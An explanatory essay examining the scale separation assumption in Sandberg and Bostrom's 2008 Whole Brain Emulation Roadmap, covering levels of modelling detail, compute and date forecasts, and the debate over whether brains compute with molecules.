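# The scale separation hypothesis in Sandberg and Bostrom's Whole Brain Emulation Roadmap

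## What the Roadmap assumes

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for copying a brain into software. Engineers would scan a particular brain in fine detail, build a computer model from the scan and run it. If the model were good enough, it would behave in essentially the same way as the original. In science fiction this is called uploading. On 26 and 27 May 2007 the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University, held a workshop on what such a project would require, with specialists in computational neuroscience, brain scanning, computing, nanotechnology and neurobiology. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, both researchers at the institute, wrote up the results in *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008). The Roadmap, as it is usually called, sets out the technologies that emulation would need and the assumptions behind the plan.

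The Roadmap lists its assumptions in keeping with the writer Nick Szabo's idea of a "falsifiable design", which holds that anyone who proposes a technology that does not exist yet should name its untested claims and the experiments that could test them. One assumption on the list is scale separation, the idea that a model of the brain can stop at some level of detail and ignore everything finer. The Roadmap warns that emulation is infeasible if no such level exists.

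### Emulation, success and levels of detail

The word "emulation" comes from computing, where one program can stand in for another machine. Sandberg and Bostrom call a model a simulation if it reproduces a system's outward results or some of its properties, and an emulation if it reproduces the system's internal causal dynamics at a chosen level of detail. An emulation produces the same outward results because its inner workings match the system's.

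The Roadmap states this more exactly in a footnote. A system has a state x that changes by a rule f, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), where I is the input, and its output is g(x(t)). A second system, with its own state X and rule F, simulates the first if it starts from nearly the same state, receives the same inputs and gives the same outputs within a tolerance. It is an emulation only if F = f, up to a one-to-one relabelling of the states. A good impressionist, for example, matches some of a person's outputs with a very different F, and so does not emulate that person.

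An emulation's purpose determines which properties it has to reproduce. Software that emulates an old computer copies the bits in memory and the way the processor handles them, without simulating the electronics. But to reproduce the look of an analogue video effect, the programmer may have to simulate the circuits too.

Sandberg and Bostrom set out a series of success criteria, the first three of which fall short of emulation. Criterion 1a is a parts list, an inventory of the objects at some size scale with their properties and interactions. Criterion 1b is a complete three-dimensional scan of a brain. Criterion 2, the brain database, combines the two, so that each thing in the scan corresponds to an object that software can run. Emulation begins at criterion 3, where the model has to show a substantial range of the basic activity common to the species, such as slow-wave sleep. Criterion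 4 requires the full range of the species' behaviour and learning. Criterion 5 requires the model's activity to be closer to the original brain's than any other brain's would be. The last three criteria are a copy able to fill a social role, such as a job (6a), one with the same kind of subjective experience (6b) and one that counts as a continuation of the same person (6c). Sandberg and Bostrom mostly leave these three aside as too poorly understood.

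A separate scale, adapted from one that the workshop participant John Fiala introduced, grades detail. It has eleven levels. The coarsest three represent computational modules, brain regions and the average activity of groups of neurons. The finest three track where protein complexes sit inside cells, then single molecules, then quantum interactions. Most of the argument about scale separation concerns the levels between, each of which keeps what the one before it contains:

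- Level 4, spiking neural network: adds when neurons fire and the changing state of their synapses.
- Level 5, electrophysiology: adds ion channels (protein pores in the cell membrane), ion concentrations, currents and voltages.
- Level 6, metabolome: adds concentrations of neurotransmitters and of metabolites, the small molecules of cell chemistry.
- Level 7, proteome: adds concentrations of proteins and the activity of genes.
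- Level 8, states of protein complexes: adds the way proteins have assembled into larger structures.

Most of the workshop's participants favoured levels 4 to 6. A fine-grained model, further down the scale, needs vast quantities of simple data, such as which molecule is where, and an immensely powerful computer. A coarse model needs far less data and computing power, but its builders must first work out what a region of the brain computes, which is much harder to understand than the mechanics of molecules.

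### Two statements of the assumption

Sandberg and Bostrom state the scale separation hypothesis twice, with different wording. On page 12 they write that, at some resolution between the atomic and the macroscopic, "there exists at least one cut-off" at which meeting criteria 1a and 1b "also enables the higher criteria to be met". On page 15 they write that meeting criterion 2 at the cut-off is "sufficient for meeting one or more of the higher criteria".

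The page 12 claim starts from a parts list and a raw scan, whereas the page 15 claim starts from a finished database, in which someone has already identified the synapses and estimated their properties from the images. This step could fail for reasons unrelated to scales. For example, if a microscope image does not show how strongly a synapse acts, the page 12 claim fails for that kind of scan, but the page 15 claim may still be true.

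The two versions also differ in how much they claim. The version on page 12 covers "the higher criteria" without exception, which taken literally includes consciousness and personal identity. The version on page 15 requires only one of them. A database would satisfy it by running a generic brain that sleeps and wakes, even if the database contained nothing specific to the person whose brain was scanned.

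Both assume that, at the cut-off, the brain's larger and slower processes are "not functionally sensitive" to the smaller and faster ones. This must mean that a model at the cut-off already contains whatever matters to function, not that nothing small ever matters, since stimulating a single neuron can sway an animal's decision. If there were no cut-off, processes below the modelled level would keep affecting those above it, and nothing in the model would produce those effects. Such a model might still help biologists simulate particular phenomena, but it would not be a one-to-one model of the brain.

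### Lasers, computers and turbulence

Sandberg and Bostrom draw on the philosopher Rafaela Hillerbrand to explain why a gap between scales lets a modeller leave things out. Hillerbrand treats scale separation as a condition for quantitative prediction. Processes that differ by orders of magnitude in size, energy or speed can uncouple. Astronomers can calculate the Earth's orbit quite well from the Earth and the Sun alone because every other body's pull on the Earth is orders of magnitude weaker than the Sun's. The two-body calculation would fail if something the size of Jupiter occasionally passed close by.

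The Roadmap's own first example is the laser. A laser cavity holds something like 10²³ atoms, and a full description needs three coupled equations for every one of them, which no computer can solve. Near the point where laser light sets in, however, the light field changes very slowly while the atoms still respond very fast. In simplified form, with a for the state of an atom and E for the strength of the light field:

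da/dt = −γ(a − cE)

The atom relaxes at the rate γ towards the value cE, which the light sets. If E hardly changes in the time 1/γ, the atom stays close to this value, and a physicist can write a ≈ cE. Substituting this for every atom leaves a closed equation for the light alone, which still includes the atoms' effect through the constant c. A cut-off therefore replaces the fast process with its effect on the slow one. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that synapses might allow the same treatment, with a simple rule for signals and synaptic strengths in place of the detailed chemistry.

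Engineers build the gap into digital computers. A circuit treats a voltage above one threshold as a 1 and a voltage below another as a 0, so small variations in the current don't change the logic. The Carboncopies Foundation's *Updating the Roadmap to Whole Brain Emulation Part 5* (2020), a notice for a workshop on scale separation, uses a Nintendo emulator as its example. The emulator must reproduce the console's bitwise operations and its input and output, but it does not need to reproduce the original chips or the quality of their silicon.

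The Roadmap offers turbulence as an example of a system without scale separation. Large eddies in a fluid break up into smaller ones, and those into smaller ones again, until friction within the fluid dissipates the motion. Eddies of many sizes are active at once, with no gap between the sizes. In such a case, Sandberg and Bostrom write, large-scale prediction becomes "impossible without simulating the entire microscale".

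Yet engineers routinely predict turbulent flows. Osborne Reynolds proposed in 1895 to average the equations of fluid motion over the turbulent fluctuations, as Bistafa (2024) recounts in *200 Years of the Navier-Stokes Equation*. The averaged equations describe the mean flow, but they add six unknowns, the stresses that the fluctuations exert on it, without adding equations to determine them. A turbulence model estimates these stresses. According to Bistafa, most engineering work doesn't require resolving the fluctuations themselves. *Toward a unified data-driven turbulence model through multi-objective learning* (2025) reports that routine industrial simulation still relies mainly on solvers of this type, and that resolving every scale takes a prohibitive amount of computation.

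The Roadmap's example is therefore too strong as stated, but part of it holds. In the laser, the constant c follows from the equations for the atoms, but engineers have to bring in a turbulence model from outside and rely on measurements to do so. The accepted formula for friction in pipes, for example, goes back to Johann Nikuradse's experiments with rough pipes, published in 1933. A brain model without a clean gap between scales would probably need a similar addition, which someone would have to fit to data from living brains.

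Engineers give up predicting the individual flow. In *Spontaneous stochasticity amplifies even thermal noise to the largest scales of turbulence*, Bandak, Mailybaev and colleagues (2024) asked how long such a flow stays predictable given the random motion of molecules. They used a simplified model with one variable for each size of eddy and added noise with a dimensionless strength of about 2.6 × 10⁻³⁹, to match thermal noise in air near the ground. The noise disturbed the smallest eddies, these disturbed larger ones, and within a few turnover times the disturbance had randomised the largest. By their formula, with atmospheric values, eddies ten centimetres across become unpredictable after about two seconds, and eddies a kilometre across after about 17 minutes. Weaker noise would hardly lengthen these times. But the flow's statistics were the same for both kinds of noise they tried. They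 had not confirmed this amplification of noise in the full equations of fluid motion.

Turbulence has a usable cut-off for predicting the average drag on a wing, but not for predicting the position of each eddy an hour from now. Even a simulation of every molecule would need to start from molecular motions that nobody can know.

By Sandberg and Bostrom's own standard, emulation is closer to the drag problem. They note in the same footnote that even three neurons can behave chaotically. Two copies of a brain that started in slightly different states would diverge, and under the strict definition no model could simulate a brain. They propose a weaker test, under which a model whose errors are smaller than the brain's own noise is "practically indistinguishable from a possible evolution of the original system". The emulation then only has to do something the person might have done. Noise also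 limits the numerical precision that a model needs. Each extra bit in a stored value improves the ratio of signal to rounding error by about 6 decibels, so rounding errors soon fall below the noise from unreliable synapses, heat and background electrical activity.

This noise standard is stricter than it looks, because random noise at many synapses tends to average out, whereas a mistake in a model can push every synapse the same way and add up. Averaging also discards the individual eddies in a turbulent fluid. Criterion 5 requires emulating an individual, so memories and skills would have to survive whatever the model smooths over. Randal Koene, a neuroscientist who belonged to the 2007 working group, told the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) that brains do a lot to make themselves predictable, for instance by firing in bursts and using redundant groups of neurons. Turbulent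 fluids do nothing similar, so there is some reason to think that memories and skills could survive.

### What the assumption does not cover

Several other assumptions on page 15 are easy to confuse with scale separation. Computability is the assumption that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, could compute brain activity, or at least every part of it that affects behaviour. This could be true even if the brain had no cut-off above the level of atoms. Non-organicism is the assumption that emulating a brain requires knowing its parts and how they interact, but not understanding the whole. It doesn't specify how small those parts are.

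Component tractability and simulation tractability both concern the level at which the cut-off falls. Component tractability means that scientists can understand the parts at that level well enough to model them accurately, and simulation tractability means that a practical computer can run the resulting model. A cut-off at the level of individual atoms would satisfy scale separation but not simulation tractability.

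Multiple realizability is the philosophical claim that the same mental state can occur in different physical materials. Sandberg and Bostrom need it only for criterion 6b, which requires the emulation to have subjective experience. Even if a brain has a suitable cut-off and its emulation behaves flawlessly, the emulation might have no experience.

When MIRI went through the list with Koene, he answered "Yes-ish" on scale separation. He expected a mixture of levels. A model of the timing and pattern of spikes might be enough for much of the brain, with finer detail needed in places, perhaps to distinguish types of receptor. The assumption allows this, since the cut-off can be at different levels in different parts of the brain.

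### A weak reading and a strong one

Taken literally, the assumption is only that a cut-off exists at some unspecified scale. Sandberg and Bostrom count the atomic scale among the likely candidates, though their definition places the cut-off above it. This weak reading is very hard to refute. A critic would have to show that brain function depends on something finer than atoms, presumably quantum effects beyond ordinary chemistry, and Sandberg and Bostrom found no evidence of any. They cite estimates suggesting that quantum superpositions in neurons last between 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹³ seconds, which is about ten orders of magnitude too short to affect neural activity. They add that even if those estimates were wrong, a suitable quantum computer might be able to run the emulation.

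The Roadmap concentrates on levels 4 to 6 rather than on atom-by-atom emulation, so its practical interest depends on a strong reading of the hypothesis, in which a cut-off lies somewhere near those levels. Sandberg and Bostrom come close to saying this in their list of uncertainties, where they write that separation must occur "at a sufficiently high scale-level", or emulation would be severely limited or infeasible. Support for the weak reading does not establish the strong one, because an atom-by-atom model could work even if nobody could model a synapse without its proteins.

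Experiments can test the strong reading. Sandberg and Bostrom propose to emulate small parts of nervous systems at several resolutions and compare each model with the original. If a coarse model reproduces a part's function, a sufficient separation exists for that part at that level or above it. A failure is harder to interpret because it has several possible causes, and critics of emulation do not all have the same one in mind.

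Some hold that no level of detail is sufficient, because finer details always change the function. Only this objection contradicts the weak reading, and if it is right, the project cannot succeed. Chaos alone does not prove the objection under the noise standard.

A much weaker claim is that the cut-off exists but lies lower than hoped, at the level of protein complexes or single molecules. If this is true, the strong reading is false. Emulation would still be possible in principle, but it would need far more data and computing.

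Even if the cut-off lies exactly where Sandberg and Bostrom want it, the data may be out of reach. In the MIRI interview, Koene's main criticism of the 2008 report was that it dealt almost entirely with structure and did not explicitly address system identification, the task of working out what an unknown component does from its inputs and outputs. He expected this task to require extensive recordings of brain activity as well as scans. A finer scan of dead tissue may not supply the same information. The difficulty of getting the data counts as an objection to scale separation under the page 12 wording. The page 15 wording is the better version to test because it assumes a finished database, which separates the question of where the cut-off lies from the question of whether the data can be obtained.

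## How the assumption shapes feasibility and dates

The position of the cut-off determines how finely to scan the brain tissue, how much data to store and how fast the computer has to be. Sandberg and Bostrom did not know where the cut-off lies, so they worked out the requirements for each level separately and estimated when a buyer could afford them.

### The workshop poll and the scan

The workshop's preference for levels 4 to 6 came from an informal poll on the resolution emulation would need. Two participants were more hopeful about coarser models. Two others suggested that some elements at levels 8 to 9 might be necessary at first, although most of a mature emulation could run at levels 4 to 5. The Roadmap acknowledges only thirteen participants by name, and the poll recorded opinions rather than measurements.

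For levels 4 to 6 the group settled on a scan with voxels (three-dimensional pixels) of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres. The thinnest nerve fibres can be 50 nanometres across or less, and the voxels have to be much narrower than a fibre to resolve it. For a brain of volume V, the number of voxels is

N = V / (Δx · Δy · Δz)

With V at about 1.4 litres, that makes about 1.1 × 10²¹ voxels, or roughly a zettabyte (a billion terabytes) at one byte each. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates 2 to 2.8 zettabytes for cubic voxels 10 nanometres wide, at two bytes each. Widening the voxels to 25 nanometres reduces the storage needed by a factor of about 16. For comparison, Schons's *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* puts the world's entire data storage in 2025 at tens to hundreds of zettabytes.

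Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a level 5 model takes up 10,000 terabytes, about a hundred-thousandth of the size of the raw scan images, because the software keeps only the structures it finds in them. But the software can't find what the microscope doesn't record. Electron microscopes show the shapes of neurons and their connections but little of their chemistry, so a cut-off at level 6 would probably require a different kind of scan as well as a sharper one. One candidate is expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue until light microscopes can resolve synapses. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, this method can show four to six kinds of protein in one imaging pass and up to 20 with repeated staining. Each extra round adds proportionally to the cost.

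### From levels to dates

The Roadmap estimates the required computing power by multiplying the number of things the model has to update, the number of operations per update, and the number of time steps per second. The result is in FLOPS, or floating-point operations (basic arithmetic) per second. Modeling the brain at a finer level increases the number of things to update and sometimes the number of time steps. A network of spiking neurons can run at 1,000 steps per second. Level 5 needs 10,000 because ion channels open in about 0.1 milliseconds, and tracking single molecules needs 10¹⁵.

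Sandberg and Bostrom then asked in what year a million dollars would buy that much computing if past trends continued. On the trend for commodity computers, the ordinary kind, FLOPS per dollar rise tenfold every 6.4 years. On the trend for supercomputers they rise tenfold every 3.7 years. These are the Roadmap's figures for running a human brain in real time:

| Level | Memory (terabytes) | Processing (FLOPS) | Earliest year for $1 million, commodity trend | Earliest year for $1 million, supercomputer trend |
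|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, spiking neural network | 8,000 | 10¹⁸ | 2042 | 2019 |
| 5, electrophysiology | 10,000 | 10²² | 2068 | 2033 |
| 6, metabolome | 10⁶ | 10²⁵ | 2087 | 2044 |
| 8, states of protein complexes | 10⁸ | 10²⁷ | 2100 | 2052 |
| 10, single molecules | 3.1 × 10¹⁴ | 10⁴³ | 2201 | 2111 |

The rule behind the years is simple. If D is the number of years per tenfold gain, moving from a demand of C₁ to a demand of C₂ costs a delay of

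Δt = D · log₁₀(C₂ / C₁)

Level 6 needs a thousand times as much processing as level 5, or three tenfold increases. Each tenfold increase takes 6.4 years on the commodity trend and 3.7 years on the supercomputer trend, so level 6 would arrive about 19 or 11 years after level 5, respectively.

A thousandfold error therefore shifts the forecast by only a decade or two, and Sandberg and Bostrom remark that exact numbers are unnecessary because another factor of ten adds only about five years. But this holds only while prices keep falling. Reaching level 8 on the commodity trend requires more than 90 years of unbroken growth from 2008. The Roadmap's appendix cites a 2004 study in which DeBenedictis expected heat to become the main obstacle within 10 to 20 years, with machines ending up somewhere between 10¹⁸ and 10²¹ FLOPS. Level 5 requires ten times the upper end of that range.

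### Errors in the table

The level 4 row lists 10¹⁵ connections, 10 operations each and 1,000 steps per second, which multiply to 10¹⁹, but the row mistakenly gives 10¹⁸. Its years are based on the mistaken figure, so the correction moves them to about 2048 and 2023. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* repeats the uncorrected number.

The Level 5 estimate may instead be ten times too high. The Roadmap divides neurons into compartments, stretches short enough to treat as having a single voltage, and gives a figure of 1,000 operations per millisecond for each. For 10¹⁵ compartments, that is 10²¹ FLOPS. The printed 10²² is right only if each compartment needs 1,000 operations for each of the ten steps in a millisecond.

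A larger problem is that the whole supercomputer column seems to start from Roadrunner, a machine at Los Alamos National Laboratory that reached about 10¹⁵ FLOPS in 2008 and cost around $100 million, not $1 million. By the formula in the Roadmap's appendix, $1 million buys 10²² FLOPS in about 2041 rather than in 2033, the printed year. The printed years fit a budget of about $100 million.

### Is mid-century realistic?

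Sandberg and Bostrom conclude that "if electrophysiological models are enough", human brain emulations should be possible before mid-century. This still holds on the supercomputer trend, where the corrected date is 2041. On the commodity trend, it fails for a million-dollar project, which would not be feasible until 2068. A billion dollars buys a thousand times as much computing, which moves the date 19.1 years earlier, to 2049, just before mid-century. At level 6, the billion-dollar project would not be feasible until 2068.

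Prices since 2008 have followed the slower trend. Zanichelli and colleagues list El Capitan, an American supercomputer, at 1.74 × 10¹⁸ FLOPS and give $600 million as a typical price for a leading machine. At that price, a dollar bought about 280 times as many FLOPS in 2024 as it had with Roadrunner 16 years earlier. Before adjusting for inflation, that is a tenfold gain every 6.5 years, almost exactly the commodity rate. The supercomputer formula predicted a gain of about 21,000 times over the same period. It gave 2019 as the date for level 4, but in 2024 $100 million bought only about a third of even the uncorrected requirement.

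If prices kept falling from El Capitan's level at the observed rate, 10²² FLOPS would cost a billion dollars in about 2047 and a million in about 2067. So the mid-century conclusion still holds for a very well-funded project, provided that level 5 is enough and prices keep falling for another two decades. Chips built for AI are cheaper for the same nominal speed because they calculate with fewer digits. But even at this lower precision, Colossus, a cluster that xAI built with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, has a theoretical peak of about 10²⁰ FLOPS, a hundredth of the level 5 figure.

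Level 5 covers a wide range of models. Zanichelli and colleagues call hardware requirements "radically uncertain", mainly because nobody knows how much biological detail is necessary, and they estimate the requirements of two sample models. The more detailed one gives each neuron five compartments governed by the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, the standard description of currents through ion channels. The LessWrong essay uses their data to estimate that this model would need 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOPS for a human brain. That is about 700 times less than the Roadmap's figure for level 5, which assumes about 10,000 compartments per neuron. By the Roadmap's rule, the difference amounts to 18 years on the commodity trend, nearly as much as the step from level 5 to level 6. The five-compartment model leaves out long-term changes in synapses, so it could not form new memories and would not meet criterion 4, which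 requires the full range of learning.

### What today's machines can run

In the Roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom expected processing to be a harder problem than memory. By their figures, a million dollars would buy enough memory for level 5 by 2019. In practice, moving data has become the bottleneck. Zanichelli and colleagues report that every two years, peak processing speed has roughly tripled, while the rate at which chips can read memory has grown by a factor of 1.6 and the speed of links between chips by 1.4. Sandberg and Bostrom noticed that storage capacity was growing faster than access speed, but their dates don't account for this.

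The LessWrong essay argues that the five-compartment model would need about 200,000 H100 chips, because brain simulations can't use the chip's specialised circuits for AI. Updating a synapse only when a spike arrives cuts the calculation to between 3 × 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸ FLOPS, but the computer must still hold 3 to 5 petabytes (thousands of terabytes) of data describing the synapses, including idle ones. The essay's final estimate is 10,000 to 40,000 chips to run one emulation in real time. These are rough calculations, made with an AI model's help, and the lower end looks optimistic, since 3 petabytes would fill 37,500 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each.

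Researchers have already run very simple models at human scale. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a simulation by Lu and colleagues at Fudan University, with 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 graphics processors. It ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time, depending on how often the neurons fired. Its neurons belong at level 4, but it had only about a twentieth of the synapses that the Roadmap assumes. If the computation required grows in proportion to the number of synapses, a full level 4 model in real time would need roughly 1,400 to 2,500 times as much effective computing power.

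The simulation provides little evidence about whether level 4 is sufficient. Lu and colleagues had no wiring diagram, so they estimated the connections from brain scans with voxels three millimetres wide. Activity in the model had a correlation of 0.75 with measured brain signals across the cortex, but the researchers had tuned the model's parameters to signals of that kind. An earlier Japanese simulation of the cerebellum, with 68 billion neurons, had similar limits and ran 578 times slower than real time.

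Smaller brains need much less hardware to simulate. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons estimates that the simplest possible model of a mouse brain needs about 20 graphics processors, compared with 20,000 for a human brain. More detailed rodent simulations cover only parts of the brain. Schons mentions one from the Swiss Blue Brain Project that has 4.2 million neurons, about 2 per cent of the neurons in a rat's brain.

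### Dates for hardware, not for success

Each year in the Roadmap's table is an estimate of when the necessary computer will be affordable if a given level of emulation is enough. Sandberg and Bostrom list the existence of a suitable scale separation first among their uncertainties. They also make finding the right level one of the project's milestones, but give no date for it. They write that without an early answer, researchers would have to work on several levels at once.

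Not knowing which level of detail is needed could delay the first emulation, even if a fairly coarse level would be enough. Sandberg and Bostrom expect that early emulations may have to include finer detail than later ones, because their builders won't yet know what they can leave out. The two workshop participants who named levels 8 to 9 expected the same. If so, the first emulation might need the hardware for level 8, which the table dates to 2100 or 2052, even if engineers later discovered that level 5 would have been enough.

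*Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) replaced the Roadmap's fixed levels with a probability distribution. The model simulated 100,000 possible futures. For each one, it randomly drew a budget between a million and a billion dollars and the required emulation level, using a distribution centred on detailed electrophysiology with a spread of one level. It also drew a path for computing prices and dates for success in scanning and in neuroscience. Emulation arrived once all the requirements were met.

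Half of the successful runs had produced an emulation by 2064, and the middle half fell between 2053 and 2080. Only 2.4 per cent produced one before 2040. In 20 per cent of all runs, the hardware never became good enough. The results depended heavily on the assumption about computing prices. In *Computing Cost Floor Soon*, the economist Robin Hanson objected that the curve in an earlier version of Sandberg's model made costs hit a floor too soon. In the later version, Sandberg also tried a single exponential with no floor. This moved the median to 2115, because the curve follows the slow long-run trend and misses the faster progress after 2000.

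The model's treatment of the level is its weaker part. If the draw follows a bell curve centred on level 5, fewer than one run in a hundred reaches level 8, yet two people in a small workshop thought early emulations might need that much detail. Every run also draws some level, so the model assumes scale separation from the start. Sandberg is fairly open about this. He says there will be no emulation if a key assumption is false, and he thinks nobody can estimate the probability of that. The 2064 median is a date for emulation "if it ever arrives", and he describes the distributions as his own guesses.

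Sandberg's model includes scanning and neuroscience, and one of them arrives last in 43 per cent of runs. Alstott (2014), in *Will We Hit a Wall*, points out that forecasts usually consider only a fraction of the technologies that emulation depends on, and that a slow one among the rest could delay everything. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), which summarises a report by Zanichelli and colleagues, identifies experimental data as the main barrier, ahead of hardware and algorithms. The roundworm *C. elegans* supports this view. It has about 300 neurons, and Schons estimates that a single chip from the 1980s could have run 2,000 simple ones. By that estimate, the hardware to emulate the worm has existed for some forty years, but there is still no accurate emulation of it.

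## The argument that brains compute with molecules

The physicist Richard Jones argues that a cut-off near levels 4 to 6 is unlikely because brains process information with molecules. In an essay on his blog, Soft Machines' *Your mind will not be uploaded*, he sets a target close to criterion 5, a simulation that predicts how a particular person will behave and convinces an outside observer that it has captured that person's identity. His argument against it has four steps:

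1. Software can emulate a computer chip because engineers gave the chip a digital layer, which is insensitive to the physics underneath.
2. Brains evolved without a designer, so there is no reason to expect such a layer in a brain.
3. Signalling proteins act as logic gates, which makes the molecule the basic unit of biological computation.
4. A true simulation of a brain must therefore be molecular, and no foreseeable computer could run one.

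The four steps contradict the strong reading of scale separation but not the weak one, since they allow a cut-off at the level of molecules. Jones is confident that uploading will come too late for anyone alive today, but much more tentative about whether it is impossible in principle. He traces the random motion of molecules to quantum fluctuations, which might make some human decisions unpredictable even in theory. But the noise standard doesn't require an emulation to predict exactly what someone will do.

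Part of the essay is about obtaining data, not about where the cut-off lies. The equations for a synapse contain parameters that differ from one synapse to the next and change as the brain learns. Jones writes that without a molecular understanding of the neuron, someone would have to measure these parameters at every synapse.

### Does a clean layer need a designer?

The first step is sound, because a chip's voltage thresholds make small physical differences irrelevant. Jones then asks why a brain should have a similar layer, "unless someone designed it that way".

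Natural selection could have produced scale separation in brains, as it has produced many other features that look designed, and Jones doesn't explain why scale separation should be an exception. Some systems have the property without either a designer or selection. Engineers can calculate how water flows through a pipe or heat through a wall without knowing where each molecule is. So the second step doesn't follow from the fact that brains evolved. These examples don't show that brains have a clean layer, however, because turbulent flow also arises without a designer and lacks a clean separation of scales.

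Robin Hanson goes further in his Overcoming Bias post *Reply to Jones on Ems* ("ems" are emulated minds). He argues that evolution does design things and that its designs are modular. For example, the body has one main type of muscle for many tasks and one main system for sending fast signals. Jones had objected that a brain's signals keep remodelling its hardware, as synapses strengthen and weaken. Hanson replies that field-programmable gate arrays allow this too, because a user can rewire these chips by loading new data. So a machine can change its wiring and keep its digital layer. But the manufacturer fixes the chip's possible settings in advance, whereas the change in a synapse depends on its chemistry. An emulation would need a rule for how synapses change, and a neuron-level model would work only if that rule used quantities already in the model, such as the timing of spikes.

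Hanson's main argument is that any signal processor must keep its signals from mixing with its other physical properties in order to turn inputs into the right outputs. He concludes that an emulator needs to copy only the signals and how each part transforms them, a tiny fraction of the physical detail. As proof, he cites the 200,000 people who have artificial ears.

Cochlear implants are weak evidence for such a broad claim. An implant converts sound into electrical pulses on the auditory nerve, a job engineers could specify from outside. It delivers a much cruder signal than a healthy ear, and the user's brain usually needs months to learn to interpret it. A whole brain emulation would have no living brain to compensate for the model's mistakes. The implant also doesn't have to preserve any memories. Hanson's comparison with bones and lungs has the same weakness, because a replacement lung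 only has to exchange gases.

A device inside the brain is a better test. In his MIRI interview with Luke Muehlhauser, Koene pointed to Ted Berger's work on a prosthesis for part of the hippocampus, a region involved in forming memories. Berger's models describe how a piece of tissue turns incoming patterns of spikes into outgoing ones. Koene takes this as evidence that spike timing is often enough. But the prosthesis replaces only one part of a living brain, and fitting such a model requires recordings of the tissue at work.

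### The energy cost of a clean layer

The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta (2026) argues in *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence* that a clean layer would waste energy, which is a better reason to doubt that evolution would produce one. She calls a system practically medium independent if a formal description of it can feasibly run in a fundamentally different material and accounts for all the system's known capacities. Digital computers qualify, but she argues that brains do not.

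Chirimuuta illustrates the argument with a forearm used for signalling. If the signaller and the receiver agree on just two positions, the arm conveys one bit. If they use its angle, it can convey many more, limited only by how well the receiver can tell angles apart. But the second code depends on how an arm moves, so it is harder to transfer to another object. Digital machines use the first method, and they also spend energy keeping their other physical properties from interfering, for example by running fans. The brain runs on about 17 watts, and she infers that evolution could not leave most of a cell's properties unused on so little power. She cites Sterling and Laughlin, who argue that the brain does most of its signalling through local chemistry, which takes little energy, and uses spikes, which take more, for precise messages over long distances.

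Chirimuuta accepts that noise limits how far a brain can mix signals with chemistry, since cells have to prevent electrical cross-talk and unwanted chemical reactions. Hanson says every signal processor needs this isolation. Spikes suggest that evolution sometimes favoured it despite the energy required, since they use a lot of energy but are robust because they are all-or-nothing. Mixing signals with chemistry saves energy but makes signalling less reliable, and we can't tell from either argument how evolution balanced the two.

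Using a fine-grained mechanism also doesn't rule out a coarse description of its effects. An ion channel works because of the exact shape of its protein, but the Hodgkin–Huxley equations describe the current through a population of channels without representing any shapes. A coarse model could still be usable even if evolution had exploited every property of the protein.

Chirimuuta's definition allows a description that includes every molecule. She objects that running it would take too much computing, but she leaves it to later work to estimate how much a chemically detailed model would need. She also calls it an open question how much molecular detail a model can omit, and notes that Arkhipov and colleagues got surprisingly good results in 2018 from an extremely simplified model of part of the cortex.

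### How much can a model leave out?

A coarse model can work without finer detail only if it is causally closed, meaning that its present state and inputs are enough to predict its next state, or at least the probability of each possible next state. A model that includes only spikes probably isn't causally closed. For example, ATP, the molecule that cells use as fuel, also carries signals between astrocytes, which are non-neuronal cells that influence neurons. Outside cells, ATP breaks down into adenosine, which inhibits firing and makes animals sleepy. Inside neurons, it is a source of cyclic AMP, which can alter a neuron's response to the next stimulus in less than a second. If a modeller adds ATP, its movements depend on temperature, ion channels and other factors, and a sceptic can doubt that the model will become causally closed while it is still small enough to run.

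Almost anything in a cell can influence firing a little, so to refute a neuron-level model, a critic would need to find an omitted mechanism that does a major part of the brain's computing. Leaving out fluctuations in ATP, for example, might only remove a source of error, or it might shift a few spikes without changing what a redundant group of neurons computes. The modeller might also be able to replace the missing effect with a few lines of code.

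The sceptic can respond that there are so many candidates that at least one probably matters. That is plausible, but it doesn't show that a model must simulate individual molecules. If ATP matters, a model can include its concentration in each part of a neuron, which is level 6. The brain's robustness also makes it unlikely that a very large number of the candidates matter. People's memories survive fevers and the strong magnetic fields of MRI scanners, which would be surprising if thought depended delicately on everything that heat and magnetism affect.

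### Proteins as logic gates

Jones takes his third step from the biologist Dennis Bray's *Protein molecules as computational elements in living cells* (1995). Many proteins change shape, and so become more or less active, when another molecule binds to them or an enzyme attaches a phosphate group. A protein with two phosphate sites behaves somewhat like an AND gate if it is active only when both are occupied, and like an OR gate if one is enough. Linked together, such proteins could in principle carry out any logical operation.

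Bacteria use a circuit of this kind to find food. Receptors on the surface detect chemicals, and a few proteins relay the signal to the swimming motor in less than a tenth of a second. Other enzymes adjust the receptors' sensitivity over several seconds. This slower adjustment serves as a short memory, so the bacterium can detect whether conditions are improving even though it has no neurons.

In most of Bray's examples, the inputs and outputs are concentrations. He writes that the performance of a large group of proteins depends on the probability that each one is in a given state, and he calls it "more debatable" whether biologists gain anything by treating proteins as logic elements. This fits one of the cut-offs Sandberg and Bostrom suggest, where the model represents concentrations and reaction rates instead of individual molecules. But Bray also notes that many signalling proteins sit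 in clusters and pass signals by direct contact. A model that included only concentrations would miss these arrangements.

A commenter called Roko raised the issue of averages with Jones in response to a shorter version of the essay posted on Soft Machines. Roko wrote that molecules matter in fluids too, yet engineers correctly predict how fluids behave while ignoring them. Roko also argued that if each protein were a computing unit, a brain with 10¹¹ neurons and about 10⁹ proteins in each would have 10²⁰ units, far more than it seems to need. Roko added that the genome is too small to give each neuron its own molecular programme, so the differences between neurons must come from their connections. This point is weak, because learning could create molecular differences that the genome never specified.

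Jones replied that signalling molecules act individually as logic gates, so their behaviour need not average out as it does in a fluid. He agreed that only a small share of the brain's proteins process information, but said their number changes with the information being processed.

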